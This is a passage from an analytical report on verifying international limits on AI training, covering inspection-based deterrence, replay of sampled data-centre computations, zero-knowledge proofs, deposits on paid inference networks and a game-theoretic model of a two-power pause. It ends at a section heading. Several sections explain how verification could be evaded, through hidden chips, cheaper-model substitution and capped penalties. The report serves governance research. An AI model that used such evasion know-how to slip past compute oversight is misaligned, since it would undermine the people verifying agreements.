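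Continuous supervision raises the inspection probability p to 1, so the number of visits is no longer a problem, but the detection probability d remains uncertain. The six-layer report predicts that determined states could get around the measures on and beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Its feasibility estimates are based on analysis and interviews because nobody has yet tested the complete system against a state that wants to cheat.

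### What a 90% chance of detection deters

Shavit's 90% is the chance of catching a forbidden run if one takes place, so it corresponds to p·d in the deterrence condition. A run with gain g is deterred if 0.9·F ≥ g, so the penalty F must be at least 1.11 times the gain.

The 90% doesn't come from a deterrence calculation. Shavit assumed a developer who breaks the rule only if it can still appear to comply. For such a developer, exposure is always worse than giving up the run, whatever the run is worth. If that is true, the deterrence problem is already half solved. If it isn't, the inspector has to compare the penalty with the gain, and the right detection target depends on both. For the owner of 100,000 chips in the example:

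| Chance of catching the run | Inspections a year | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75 | 5 |
| 50% | 232 | 2 |
| 90% | 771 | 1.11 |
| 99% | 1,542 | 1.01 |

When the penalty is five times the gain, 75 inspections are enough to deter a violation, and the other 696 are useful for reassurance or for catching violators whom the penalty doesn't deter. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% takes twice as many inspections and lowers the necessary penalty by only 9%. Gan likewise finds that deterring a secret advance doesn't require near-certain detection. But when the penalty is smaller than the gain, no number of inspections is enough.

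That last case is possible when the violator is a state. Governments can fine a company, prosecute its managers or cut off its supply of chips. A finding against another state may lead to sanctions, a protest or nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but leave open what response would deter a violation. The table gives the penalty needed at a 90% chance of detection for some illustrative gains, depending on how many findings lead to a penalty.

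| Gain from the run | Every finding leads to the penalty | Half of findings do | One finding in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| $10 billion | $11 billion | $22 billion | $111 billion |
| $100 billion | $111 billion | $222 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $11 trillion |

A regulator could plausibly impose the penalties in the first row on a large company. Those in the last row are on the scale of a national economy, and it's hard to see who would impose them. A government that expects a decisive military or economic lead from a model may put its gain that high, and its decision to violate depends on that estimate even if it is wrong. In that case, a 90% chance of detection is still valuable because other countries will probably find out about a violation, but they have little reason to expect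 compliance.

The timing of detection makes deterrence harder. The 90% is the chance of finding the run by about a month after it ends. Since only the second half of the run produces evidence, and inspections are spread evenly over that half, the chance is about 68% when the run is three-quarters complete. By the time inspectors have proof, the developer may have a finished model, and the response window may have closed. Confiscating the chips then wouldn't undo the gain, because the developer could have copies of the weights elsewhere.

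If inspectors could find the run before the model was useful and force the developer to abandon it, a caught violator would lose the gain as well as pay the penalty. The deterrence condition with forfeiture, 0.9·(F + g) ≥ g, then requires a penalty of only 0.11 times the gain. For a gain of $100 billion, that is $11 billion, compared with $111 billion without forfeiture.

To catch runs earlier, Shavit suggests setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the real limit. With a threshold of half the limit, the inspector would have a 90% chance of finding the run by about the time it reached the limit, but would need 1,540 inspections a year instead of 771. The rule would also have to make developers report every run above the lower threshold, since an unreported run of that size would otherwise be legal. Raising the chance of detection to 99% instead would also take 1,540 inspections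 a year, but it would reduce the penalty needed much less. The advantage of early detection disappears if a model trained up to the limit is already worth having, or if a state carries on after being caught.

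## AI computing and the re-running of a sample of the work

Shavit's inspectors look for traces of a forbidden training run on randomly chosen chips, and may find them only after the run has ended. An inspector can instead record the inputs and outputs of a data centre's computers and check the work while it continues. In this method, called replay, the inspector reruns a random sample of the computations and compares the results with the recorded ones. For example, if a company declares that it answered a user's question with an approved model, running the same model on the same question should give the same answer.

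### Recording the work and running it again

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that governments could quickly add to existing data centres. Network taps copy the data that enters and leaves groups of chips, and a separate device computes a hash of each record, the kind of short code that Shavit proposed storing on the chip. The operator keeps the records but can't later alter them unnoticed, because the inspector keeps the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) adds a timestamp to each hash.

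The inspector then picks records at random. For each one, a replay server receives the input, the program and the model's weights, runs the program, and compares its output with the recorded output. The operator can't prepare only the chosen records, because it committed to all of them before the draw. Sampling also keeps the amount of computation low, which is why Cankaya relies on it.

A match shows that the operator ran the declared program, but not that the rules allow the program or that the operator has no undeclared chips elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* excludes both questions from its scope and aims only to supply evidence the operator can't tamper with.

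### Replay in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The plan could limit monitored chips to inference, which means running finished models, so that nobody could use them to train new ones. It combines replay, the re-running of a sample of the chips' work, with limits on the data that racks of chips can exchange and regular wiping of their memory.

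To enforce such a rule, the inspector has to distinguish inference from training. Rice's theorem implies that no method can classify every program correctly. Plan A avoids this problem by using a list of approved programs and models, so the inspector only has to check that the declared program is on the list and that it produced the recorded output.

An informal assessment published after the plan estimates how much of the work an inspector could check. Suppose the replay server has 1% of the data centre's computing power. It may run the operator's programs inefficiently if it uses a different type of chip, so suppose each replay takes ten times as much computing as the original. The server can then check 0.1% of the computations.

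At that rate, an operator could expect to run about 1,000 illicit computations before a check found one, though half of violators would be caught by about the 690th and 5% would get past 3,000. According to the assessment, this is tolerable as long as the size of each computation is limited, because a few thousand small computations add up to little computing.

Replay also doesn't need to be perfect, because some chips will probably remain outside the system. The plan's optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's computing power would escape monitoring. Once replay and the other measures have made training in known data centres a thousand times slower, slowing it further would achieve little, because the hidden chips would then matter more.

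### Getting the same answer twice

Replay works only if repeating an honestly performed computation gives the same result. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the type of chip and the number of requests it is handling at once. A tiny difference in rounding can change one word of an answer and every word after it.

Suppose a data centre handles 10 million requests a day and the inspector replays 10,000 of them. If one honest computation in 1,000 fails to match its replay, the inspector gets ten false alarms a day. A violator who runs 100 illicit computations a day would cause a genuine alarm only about once every ten days, so false alarms would outnumber genuine ones by 100 to one.

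The inspector could ignore small differences, but some illicit computations might then pass. The operator could instead use deterministic software, which always performs the same operations in the same order. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly use such software for training, and Thinking Machines says it reduces performance by about 5%. The operator could also record enough detail about the original computation for the replay server to reproduce it.

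Exact replay becomes harder as the work becomes more varied. Every library, compiler and communication system involved must behave deterministically, and a software update can break this. A data centre that runs a few approved models can test its software combinations in advance, but one that constantly tries new training methods would have to repeat the tests for each method.

### Whose computers run the replay

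If the inspector supplies the replay server, it can trust the result and read the program. The operator, however, has to put its model, its methods and its customers' data on a machine that it doesn't control. A strict limit on outgoing data protects the model, because at one kilobit per second, a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years to leak. But the same connection could carry about 10 megabytes a day, which is more than enough for a description of a new training method or a customer's private messages.

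Having the operator supply the server protects the operator's secrets, but the inspector then can't read the program and can check only what is visible from outside. In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed limits on the input, output and computing power of each computation. A request with a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, needs about 2 megabytes of input, while training on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much. It isn't yet clear whether such limits can prevent all useful training without affecting ordinary requests.

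The replay could also run on computers that both sides trust, as Shavit proposed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists small computing clusters of this kind as still to be developed. Cankaya avoids the need for them by having each side supply computers it trusts and comparing the results. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but they still need to control what the comparison reveals.

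### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to prove that an approved model produced a given answer while keeping the model's weights secret. The inspector wouldn't need to run the model or trust the operator's computers.

The obstacle to using proofs is the computing time they take. In the assessment's tests on very small models, proving one step of a computation took more than a million times as long as performing it. An operator that set aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs could prove about one token in a billion. A 1,000-token answer would then have about a one-in-a-million chance of being checked, compared with one in 1,000 under replay.

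Specialists replied that a proof might also have to cover every token the model had read before producing the answer. For a typical conversation of 10,000 tokens, each proof would then take about 10,000 times as much computation. The operator might avoid this by publishing hashes of the model's intermediate results in advance and proving only one step, but whether this would work is unsettled. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case the technology matures.

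### Why the timing of a check matters

Re-running one computation in 1,000 can deter violations if the penalty is large enough. Suppose each illicit computation is worth 1 to the operator and has a 0.001 chance of exposure, and the penalty is 2,000. The operator then gains 1 from a single violation but faces an expected penalty of 2, so the violation isn't worthwhile.

Now suppose the inspector looks at the results only at the end, and the operator pays one penalty of 2,000 however many violations come to light. The chance of exposing at least one of n violations is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so the operator's expected profit is

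n − 2,000·(1 − 0.999ⁿ).

If the inspector instead runs each check immediately and stops the operator at the first exposure, the operator completes (1 − 0.999ⁿ)/0.001 violations on average. The expected penalty is the same, but the gain is smaller.

| Violations planned | Chance of exposure | Expected penalty | Expected profit if checks come at the end | Expected profit if exposure stops the violator |
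|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 190 | −90 | −95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1,265 | −265 | −632 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1,901 | +1,099 | −950 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 2,000 | +8,000 | −1,000 |

With checks at the end, an operator loses money on average by committing 1,000 violations but profits by committing 3,000, even though exposure is then almost certain. The break-even point is about 1,594 violations. The penalty can never exceed 2,000, while the gain keeps growing, so once the operator expects to pay the penalty anyway, further violations increase the gain without increasing the penalty.

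If the operator must stop once it is exposed, each new violation again brings a gain of 1 and an expected penalty of 2, regardless of earlier violations. Violating is therefore unprofitable at any number. The operator can complete at most 1,000 violations on average, however many it plans.

The checks can be delayed and still deter the operator, as long as it can't complete more than about 1,594 illicit computations before the results arrive. The margin between the expected penalty and the gain determines how much delay is safe. With a penalty of 1,100, a single violation still isn't worthwhile, but the limit falls to about 190 computations. With a penalty of 5,000, it rises to about 4,970.

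The inspector could also remove the cap by charging 2,000 for every violation it finds. The expected penalty would then be twice the gain for any number of violations, even with checks at the end. But the expected penalty for 10,000 violations would be 20,000, and an operator with assets of 2,000 couldn't pay it.

These figures assume that all illicit computations are equally valuable. If they are steps in a training run and only the finished model has value, stopping the operator is more effective. A run of 3,000 steps would have a 5% chance of finishing, so its expected gain would be about 150, compared with an expected penalty of 1,901. If the first few computations provide most of the benefit, stopping the operator after them achieves less.

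### Deposits on paid computing networks

Some commercial networks already use capped penalties of this kind. They connect customers with independent companies that run AI models for a fee. The customer can't see whether a provider used the model it promised or a cheaper one, so the network reruns a random share of the queries. Each provider posts a deposit and loses some of it when it fails an audit, so its penalty can't exceed the deposit.

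Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study networks in which providers reuse deposits that already secure the Ethereum blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, considers a wider class of networks, including those that sell storage or wireless coverage. Both papers are preprints. In their models, blockchain software takes the deposit automatically, which Qazi argues removes any doubt that the network will carry out its threat.

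| | Shang and colleagues | Qazi |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per round g | The saving from running a cheaper model | The gain from whichever violation is hardest to deter |
| Audit rate p | Fixed in existing networks, but rises with suspicion in the proposed scheme | Chosen by the network |
| Audit error | None in the main analysis | Honest providers sometimes fail and violators sometimes pass |
| After a failed audit | The provider loses a share λ of its remaining deposit and continues | The provider loses a share λ, has to restore the deposit and goes on probation |
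| Discount factor δ | Depends on the chance of leaving the network and the cost of locking up money | Taken as given |

With a deposit S, the penalty for a failed audit is F = λ·S. If audits are perfect, the one-round deterrence condition is

p·λ·S ≥ g.

Suppose the fee for a query is 1, a cheaper model saves 0.25, the network audits 1% of queries, and a failed audit costs 20% of the deposit. The condition requires a deposit of 125. But after one failed audit, the provider has only 100 left, so the next failure would cost 20 instead of 25. The expected penalty per query falls to 0.20, which is less than the saving, so cheating is profitable from then on.

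Shang and colleagues calculate the deposit needed to deter a provider that plans to cheat in every round. The provider's savings have a present value of g/(1 − δ). Since its deposit shrinks by a factor of 1 − p·λ per round on average, the present value of its losses is p·λ·S/(1 − δ·(1 − p·λ)). Losses are at least as large as savings when

p·λ·S ≥ g·(1 + δ·p·λ/(1 − δ)),

which can also be written as

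S ≥ g/(p·λ) + g·δ/(1 − δ).

The added term, g·δ/(1 − δ), is the present value of everything the provider could save from the next round on. More frequent audits reduce g/(p·λ) but not this term. As in the replay example, the provider's loss is capped while its gains continue.

### How long providers expect to stay

The size of the added term depends on δ. Shang and colleagues take one round to be a day and calculate the discount factor as

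δ = (1 − daily chance of leaving) × (1 − daily cost of locked-up money).

They estimate that between 0.5% and 1.5% of providers leave each day and that locking up money costs between 0.013% and 0.020% a day, and they conclude that δ is between 0.92 and 0.98. But these figures put δ between about 0.985 (0.985 × 0.9998) and about 0.995 (0.995 × 0.99987). For δ to be between 0.92 and 0.98, between 2% and 8% of providers would have to leave each day.

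The recalculated range implies that providers stay for about 66 to 195 days on average, which fits the paper's remark that they typically stay for several months. It also makes the problem worse:

| Discount factor δ | Added deposit, as a multiple of the gain g | Total deposit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 11.5 | 127.9 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 129.8 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 137.3 |
| 0.985 | 66 | 141.4 |
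| 0.995 | 199 | 174.8 |

The same problem affects the paper's estimates for existing networks. The paper reports that cheating raises a provider's income on one of them, Sertn, by 1.5–2.5% at δ = 0.95. With the listed audit rate, penalty and savings, the formula gives only 0.14–0.24%. At δ = 0.995, it gives 1.4–2.3%, close to the reported range.

Shang and colleagues conclude that the three networks they examine pass the one-round test but fail the repeated one. They reach this conclusion by assuming deposits that barely pass the one-round test. Elsewhere, they put deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 times the query fee, far more than the 175 times that the example requires at δ = 0.995.

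Such deposits may deter a provider that answers few queries but not a busy one, which could still profit from cheating. The paper applies a daily discount factor, but its gains, fees and audits are per query. If a provider in the example answers 100 queries a day and the daily discount factor is 0.99, the condition applied to each query requires a deposit of about 2,600. With 1,000 queries a day, it requires 25,000.

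### Audits that respond to suspicion

Shang and colleagues propose making both audits and penalties depend on a provider's record. The network gives each provider a suspicion score, which rises if its answers look unusual, its response times change or it disagrees with other providers. In each round, the new score is a weighted average of the old score and the latest warning signal. The audit rate is then

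p = p₀ + β·(suspicion score), up to a maximum of 1,

where p₀ is the rate for a provider that arouses no suspicion and β determines how strongly the network reacts.

With the suggested values of p₀ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, an average warning signal of 0.45 eventually raises the audit rate from 1% to 23.5%. About half of the increase comes within 35 rounds. The share of the deposit at risk also rises, from about 20% to 50%, as evidence that the provider cheats accumulates. The deposit remains at risk for 200 rounds after the provider asks to withdraw it, though the amount at risk gradually declines.

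This check works only if a cheaper model leaves detectable signs. Shang and colleagues tested this in nine pairings of an open model with a cheaper version, replacing some of the open model's answers with the cheaper version's. The warning signal rose with the share of replaced answers in every pairing, and was stronger when the replacement was much cheaper. The tests used standardized prompts, so real queries might give a weaker signal.

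The scheme reduces cheating in simulations but doesn't always eliminate it. In theory, cheating at a steady rate becomes unprofitable once δ exceeds about 0.932. But in a simulation with δ = 0.95, the best steady rate of cheating still raised a provider's income by 6.2%, compared with 9–14% under fixed rules. Shang and colleagues attribute this profit to the test's low starting penalty, which was 10% of the deposit. The profit disappeared when they raised the starting penalty to 30%.

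False alarms are a bigger weakness. After one failed audit, the model sets the estimated probability that the provider cheats to 1, and under the update formula, later successful audits can never lower it. If an honest computation failed to match even once, the provider would face the higher penalty permanently, much like a taxpayer in Greenberg's third group.

Taking the whole deposit after one failure would also solve the problem of shrinking penalties, because a caught provider would lose its future business. In the simulations, this made every form of cheating unprofitable. But an honest provider could then lose its deposit and future business because of a rounding difference, so existing networks take only part of the deposit.

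### Restoring the deposit and going on probation

Qazi assumes that a provider must restore its deposit before continuing. In the earlier example, it would have to add 25 after each failed audit, so the next failure would again cost 25. A deposit of 125 would then remain sufficient at every discount factor. Shang and colleagues don't test this remedy, which works as long as future business is worth more to the provider than the money it has to add.

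A provider that fails an audit also earns less while on probation. Let Φ be the difference in future income between passing an audit and failing it. In this report's notation, Qazi's condition is

p·(d − α)·(λ·S + δ·Φ) ≥ g.

The condition for deterrence has the same form as the one for a polluting firm that could lose its good standing, except that here d applies to a violator who does everything possible to pass the audit. The condition must hold for every profitable violation and at every stage of probation. If d is no greater than α for a profitable violation, no deposit or probation scheme based only on passes and failures can deter that violation.

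In Qazi's example, honest service costs 10 per round, the provider could earn 2 elsewhere, and honest providers fail 5% of audits. A failed audit takes the whole deposit, and locking up money costs 10% per round. The deposit can't exceed 10, but the total threat, λ·S + δ·Φ, has to be worth 20. With a deposit of 10 and δ = 0.95, Φ has to be 10/0.95, or about 10.5.

The network has to pay an honest provider 13.5 per round during probation to keep it from leaving. It pays a provider in good standing about 24, so the average is 23.5. Without a deposit, the average would rise to 32, because the difference in pay between good standing and probation would be the only deterrent. Halving the audit rate would raise the average to 44, which would save money only if an audit cost more than about 41.

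Longer probation isn't necessarily a stronger deterrent. Suppose a provider earns 10 less per round while on probation, and the other numbers stay the same:

| Successful audits needed to leave probation | Future income at stake in good standing | Future income at stake at the start of probation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 27.2 | 8.1 |

Longer probation gives a provider in good standing more to lose. But it also leaves a provider that has just failed an audit far from full pay, so passing the next audit brings less benefit. Qazi recommends a single round of probation because he wants providers to comply at every stage. A network designed mainly to deter cheating by providers in good standing might use a longer probation and accept more cheating during it.

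The threat of probation also fails if a provider can cheaply start again under a new name. Joining must therefore cost a provider more than it would gain from a fresh start. Large deposits and long waiting times help, but they also discourage honest newcomers.

Of the services Qazi considers, AI computing is the hardest to police when audits only compare samples of output statistically. As cheap models get better at imitating expensive ones, d − α approaches zero and the necessary deposit grows without limit. A fall in d − α from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the necessary threat, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.01 makes it 80 times as large. Exact replay could keep d − α high even when two models give very similar answers, if honest providers can reproduce their own results.

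## A pause agreement between two AI powers and detection in time

Unlike providers on a computing network, two rival states have no authority above them to hold a deposit, so the main penalty for breaking an agreement may be that the other side stops keeping it too. Gan models a pause in AI development that relies on this penalty alone. The penalty deters a violation only if the other side finds out while it can still respond.

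In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Both agree to stop research that makes AI more capable and to continue research that makes it safer, but either can break the pause in secret. They pay for monitoring, which uncovers a secret advance at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. A finding helps only if it arrives within the response window w. The chance of at least one finding in that time is

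1 − e^(−m·w).

With one finding every 20 months on average (m = 0.05) and a window of 12 months, the chance is 45%.

### The four payoffs

Before the cost of monitoring, and if nobody discovers a secret advance in time, the payoffs in Gan's example are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | Both: 2.5 | Leader: 0.6. Follower: 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader: 3.2. Follower: 0.6 | Both: 1.0 |

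Each country values its survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4. They share control equally unless one of them breaks out and the other doesn't respond. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A pause that both keep is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

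Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if they both paused.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if no finding arrives in time. If one does, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with the 1.0 of a race. Complying is worth at least as much as advancing when

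2.5 ≥ 3.2·e^(−m·w) + 1.0·(1 − e^(−m·w)).

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 1.5 ≥ 2.2·e^(−m·w), and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, the chance of timely detection is 32%. The forfeiture variant of the basic deterrence condition gives the same figure. The gain from breaking out is g = 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. A violator who is caught loses this gain and also drops from 2.5 to 1.0, which acts as a penalty of F = 1.5. The required chance of detection is therefore 0.7/(1.5 + 0.7), or 32%.

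The cost of monitoring sets the upper limit on m. Each country spends 27·m on monitoring and will join only if the pause is still worth at least as much as a race, so 2.5 − 27·m ≥ 1.0 and m can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.056. Any rate between 0.032 and 0.056 can support the pause. At 0.032, each country spends 0.86 on monitoring and keeps 1.64.

A country that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require m = ln(10)/12 = 0.19, more than three times the highest rate either side would accept. Even at that highest acceptable rate, about half of all attempts would succeed.

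Monitoring also doesn't guarantee a pause. Gan shows that one is possible within the limits, but if each country expects the other to race, racing is still its best choice.

### Why the window shrinks

The follower learns partly from its own research and partly from ideas that spread from the leader. The second source fades as the follower gets closer, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag once the leader has stopped. If its own research adds a per month and the spread of ideas closes a share b of the gap G each month, it catches up after

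ln(1 + b·G/a)/b months.

A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up imply that b is about 0.133 and that b·G/a is about 3.9, so the spread of ideas initially contributes almost four times as much as the follower's own research.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability, so that pace doubles every year. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore begins with twice the value of a, and the formula gives about 8.2 months instead of 12. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.6 months.

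| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Lowest m that deters | What each side keeps after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each country would keep only 0.70, less than the 1.0 it can get by racing. The lower and upper limits on m meet when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time reaches this length at month 18.9, the last date at which the pause can hold.

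The gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed by then, so a government that watched only this gap would miss the danger. Plan A, the proposal to delay superintelligence, calls for a five-year pause.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
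| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month after a finding | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

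The figure of 31.8 is a limit of the model. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and a secret programme started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended.

A one-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, because it uses up part of a slowly shrinking window. A leader that decides in advance who can order a restart, and on what evidence, can therefore keep the pause going longer without more monitoring.

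Parity shortens the window because a follower with more computing power relies less on the leader's ideas and more on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. A follower that matches the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the violator ahead immediately, and the window has to be defined by how long a lead the violator needs. If a six-month lead is decisive, a pause is impossible from the start.

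The last date also depends on how control is divided after a race. If the leader expects 55% of control instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to break out, so the last date falls to month 10.8.

In Gan's simulations, matching safety research cuts the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the example raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each side is then less tempted to break out and is willing to give up more to prevent a breakout.

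These dates are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the cost of 27 is equally arbitrary. The direction of change is more robust, since growing computing power shortens the window in every version that has one.

### Missed findings and false ones

In the model, monitoring never produces a false finding, and both governments learn of every finding. The following calculation, which isn't in Gan's paper, shows what happens if monitoring misses some of what it should find.

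Suppose half the findings about a secret advance never reach the other government, because an analyst overlooks the evidence or an official suppresses it. The rest arrive at a rate of m/2, so m has to double from 0.032 to about 0.064 to deter a breakout. Neither country will pay for more than 0.056, so the pause can't start. Missing half the findings has the same effect as doubling the cost of monitoring. If monitoring also became half as expensive, the pause could again last until month 18.9.

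The target is harder to reach if some violations produce no findings at all. Suppose half of secret programmes are invisible to the monitoring, however intensive it is. To reach an overall chance of 32%, the inspectors must then catch 64% of the visible ones in time, which requires m = 0.084. If more than 68% are invisible, no amount of monitoring can reach 32%.

| Assumption about findings | Lowest m that deters at the start | Within the limit of 0.056? |
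|---|---|---|
| All findings arrive | 0.032 | Yes |
| Each finding has a 50% chance of getting lost | 0.064 | No |
| Half of secret programmes never produce a finding | 0.084 | No |
| 70% of secret programmes never produce a finding | Out of reach | No |

How many programmes would be invisible depends on their size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips may remain unaccounted for after investigators trace the rest to their owners. They can't rule out hidden facilities with the computing power of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. In Gan's example, the leader could initially match the follower's own research with 1.7% of its computing power, so a dangerous secret programme needn't be enormous.

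Research on better training methods can require far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a programme must eventually use more chips to reach the frontier, which makes it easier to find. Findings may therefore come late in the response window, whereas Gan's constant rate m makes them equally likely in every month.

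People may be easier to monitor than chips. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of researchers matter and suggests interviews, searches and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Monitoring people would produce fewer findings if AI systems took over most of the research, as Scher expects they may.

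False findings are a separate problem, which Gan leaves for later work. Suppose a pause that both countries keep has a 10% chance of ending in a race because of a false finding. The value of the pause falls from 2.5 to 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35. This makes a breakout more tempting, so the chance of timely detection must rise to 39% and m to 0.041. The countries also gain less from the pause, so the highest m they will accept falls to 0.05. The critical window grows to 9.8 months, and the pause can hold only until about month 8.

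Investigating each finding before responding would prevent some of this damage, as it does with nuclear safeguards. But a two-month investigation shortens the response window as much as a two-month delay in restarting, and the last date is then month 10.9.

### Would the other side really restart?

The penalty in Gan's model deters a breakout only if a government that discovers one actually restarts its own programme. By then the money for monitoring is spent either way, so the government compares only the payoffs from racing (1.0) and waiting (0.6), and it restarts. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were above 53% instead of 40%, with the other figures unchanged, waiting would be better and the threat to restart would not be credible.

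The AI Futures Project's scenario, from which Gan takes many of the model's other inputs, is more dangerous than that. Under its risk assumptions, a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait than respond, and no monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the leader's threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the pause can then hold only until month 10.4. If a full-speed programme by the leader alone carries a 25% risk, the threat is credible from the beginning, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts about three days. These results do not rule out a pause, but they make it harder to believe that fear of catastrophe alone will sustain one.

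The model also assumes that the leader suffers a decisive loss if the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits until the 36-month pause ends still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6, because the follower's research is much slower once it has no one to learn from. The assumption therefore holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it gives the follower a military advantage. If only the first to reach the most advanced level wins, a secret advance by this follower isn't decisive, and a secret advance by the leader becomes the main worry.

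Gan solves one round of decisions at each review date and doesn't link the rounds. A country that expects the pause to continue would also lose the pause's future benefits by cheating, just as a polluting firm can lose its good standing, so less monitoring might be needed. This effect would weaken as the last date approached, because fewer of those benefits would remain.

### The danger of letting inspectors in

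In Gan's model, the only cost of more monitoring is money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, doubt that this cost often prevents an agreement, since inspectors are usually cheap compared with weapons and war. They argue that inspections can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to detect cheating often enough to deter it, which sets a minimum level of transparency. But the monitoring state also learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Beyond a certain level of transparency, it would rather use that information than keep the agreement, which sets a maximum. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If the monitoring state couldn't exploit what it learned, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting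 it was to cheat.

Iraq shows how severe the conflict can be. It had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was still hiding something.

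Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but not aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so outsiders couldn't check compliance without inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly it had prepared for war.

A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles solved the problem by limiting what inspectors could learn. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept such inspections at their own sites. The final arrangement included a sensor at the exit of a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but not how the permitted ones worked.

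Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety. The arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the danger of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending. In the interwar case especially, political changes in Germany and Japan also undermined the agreements that did exist.

AI combines features of the warships and the aircraft. A large data centre is hard to hide, but finding out what its chips are doing may require access to code, models and perhaps military projects. Gan's model can include the danger of such access if we assume that what inspectors learn also helps their own country to break out. As a rough calculation, suppose the payoff from a successful breakout rises in proportion to the monitoring rate. If it rises from 3.2 to more than 3.92 at the highest affordable rate, no monitoring rate can support the pause,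 even at the start. Inspectors might also pass the leader's methods to the follower, which would shorten the response window.

Better sensors outside the other country's territory would help, as would a neutral inspector that both sides trust. Re-running a sample of a data centre's work, as in Plan A, could work like the missile sensor if the inspector learned only whether the results matched.

### Chips that enforce the agreement

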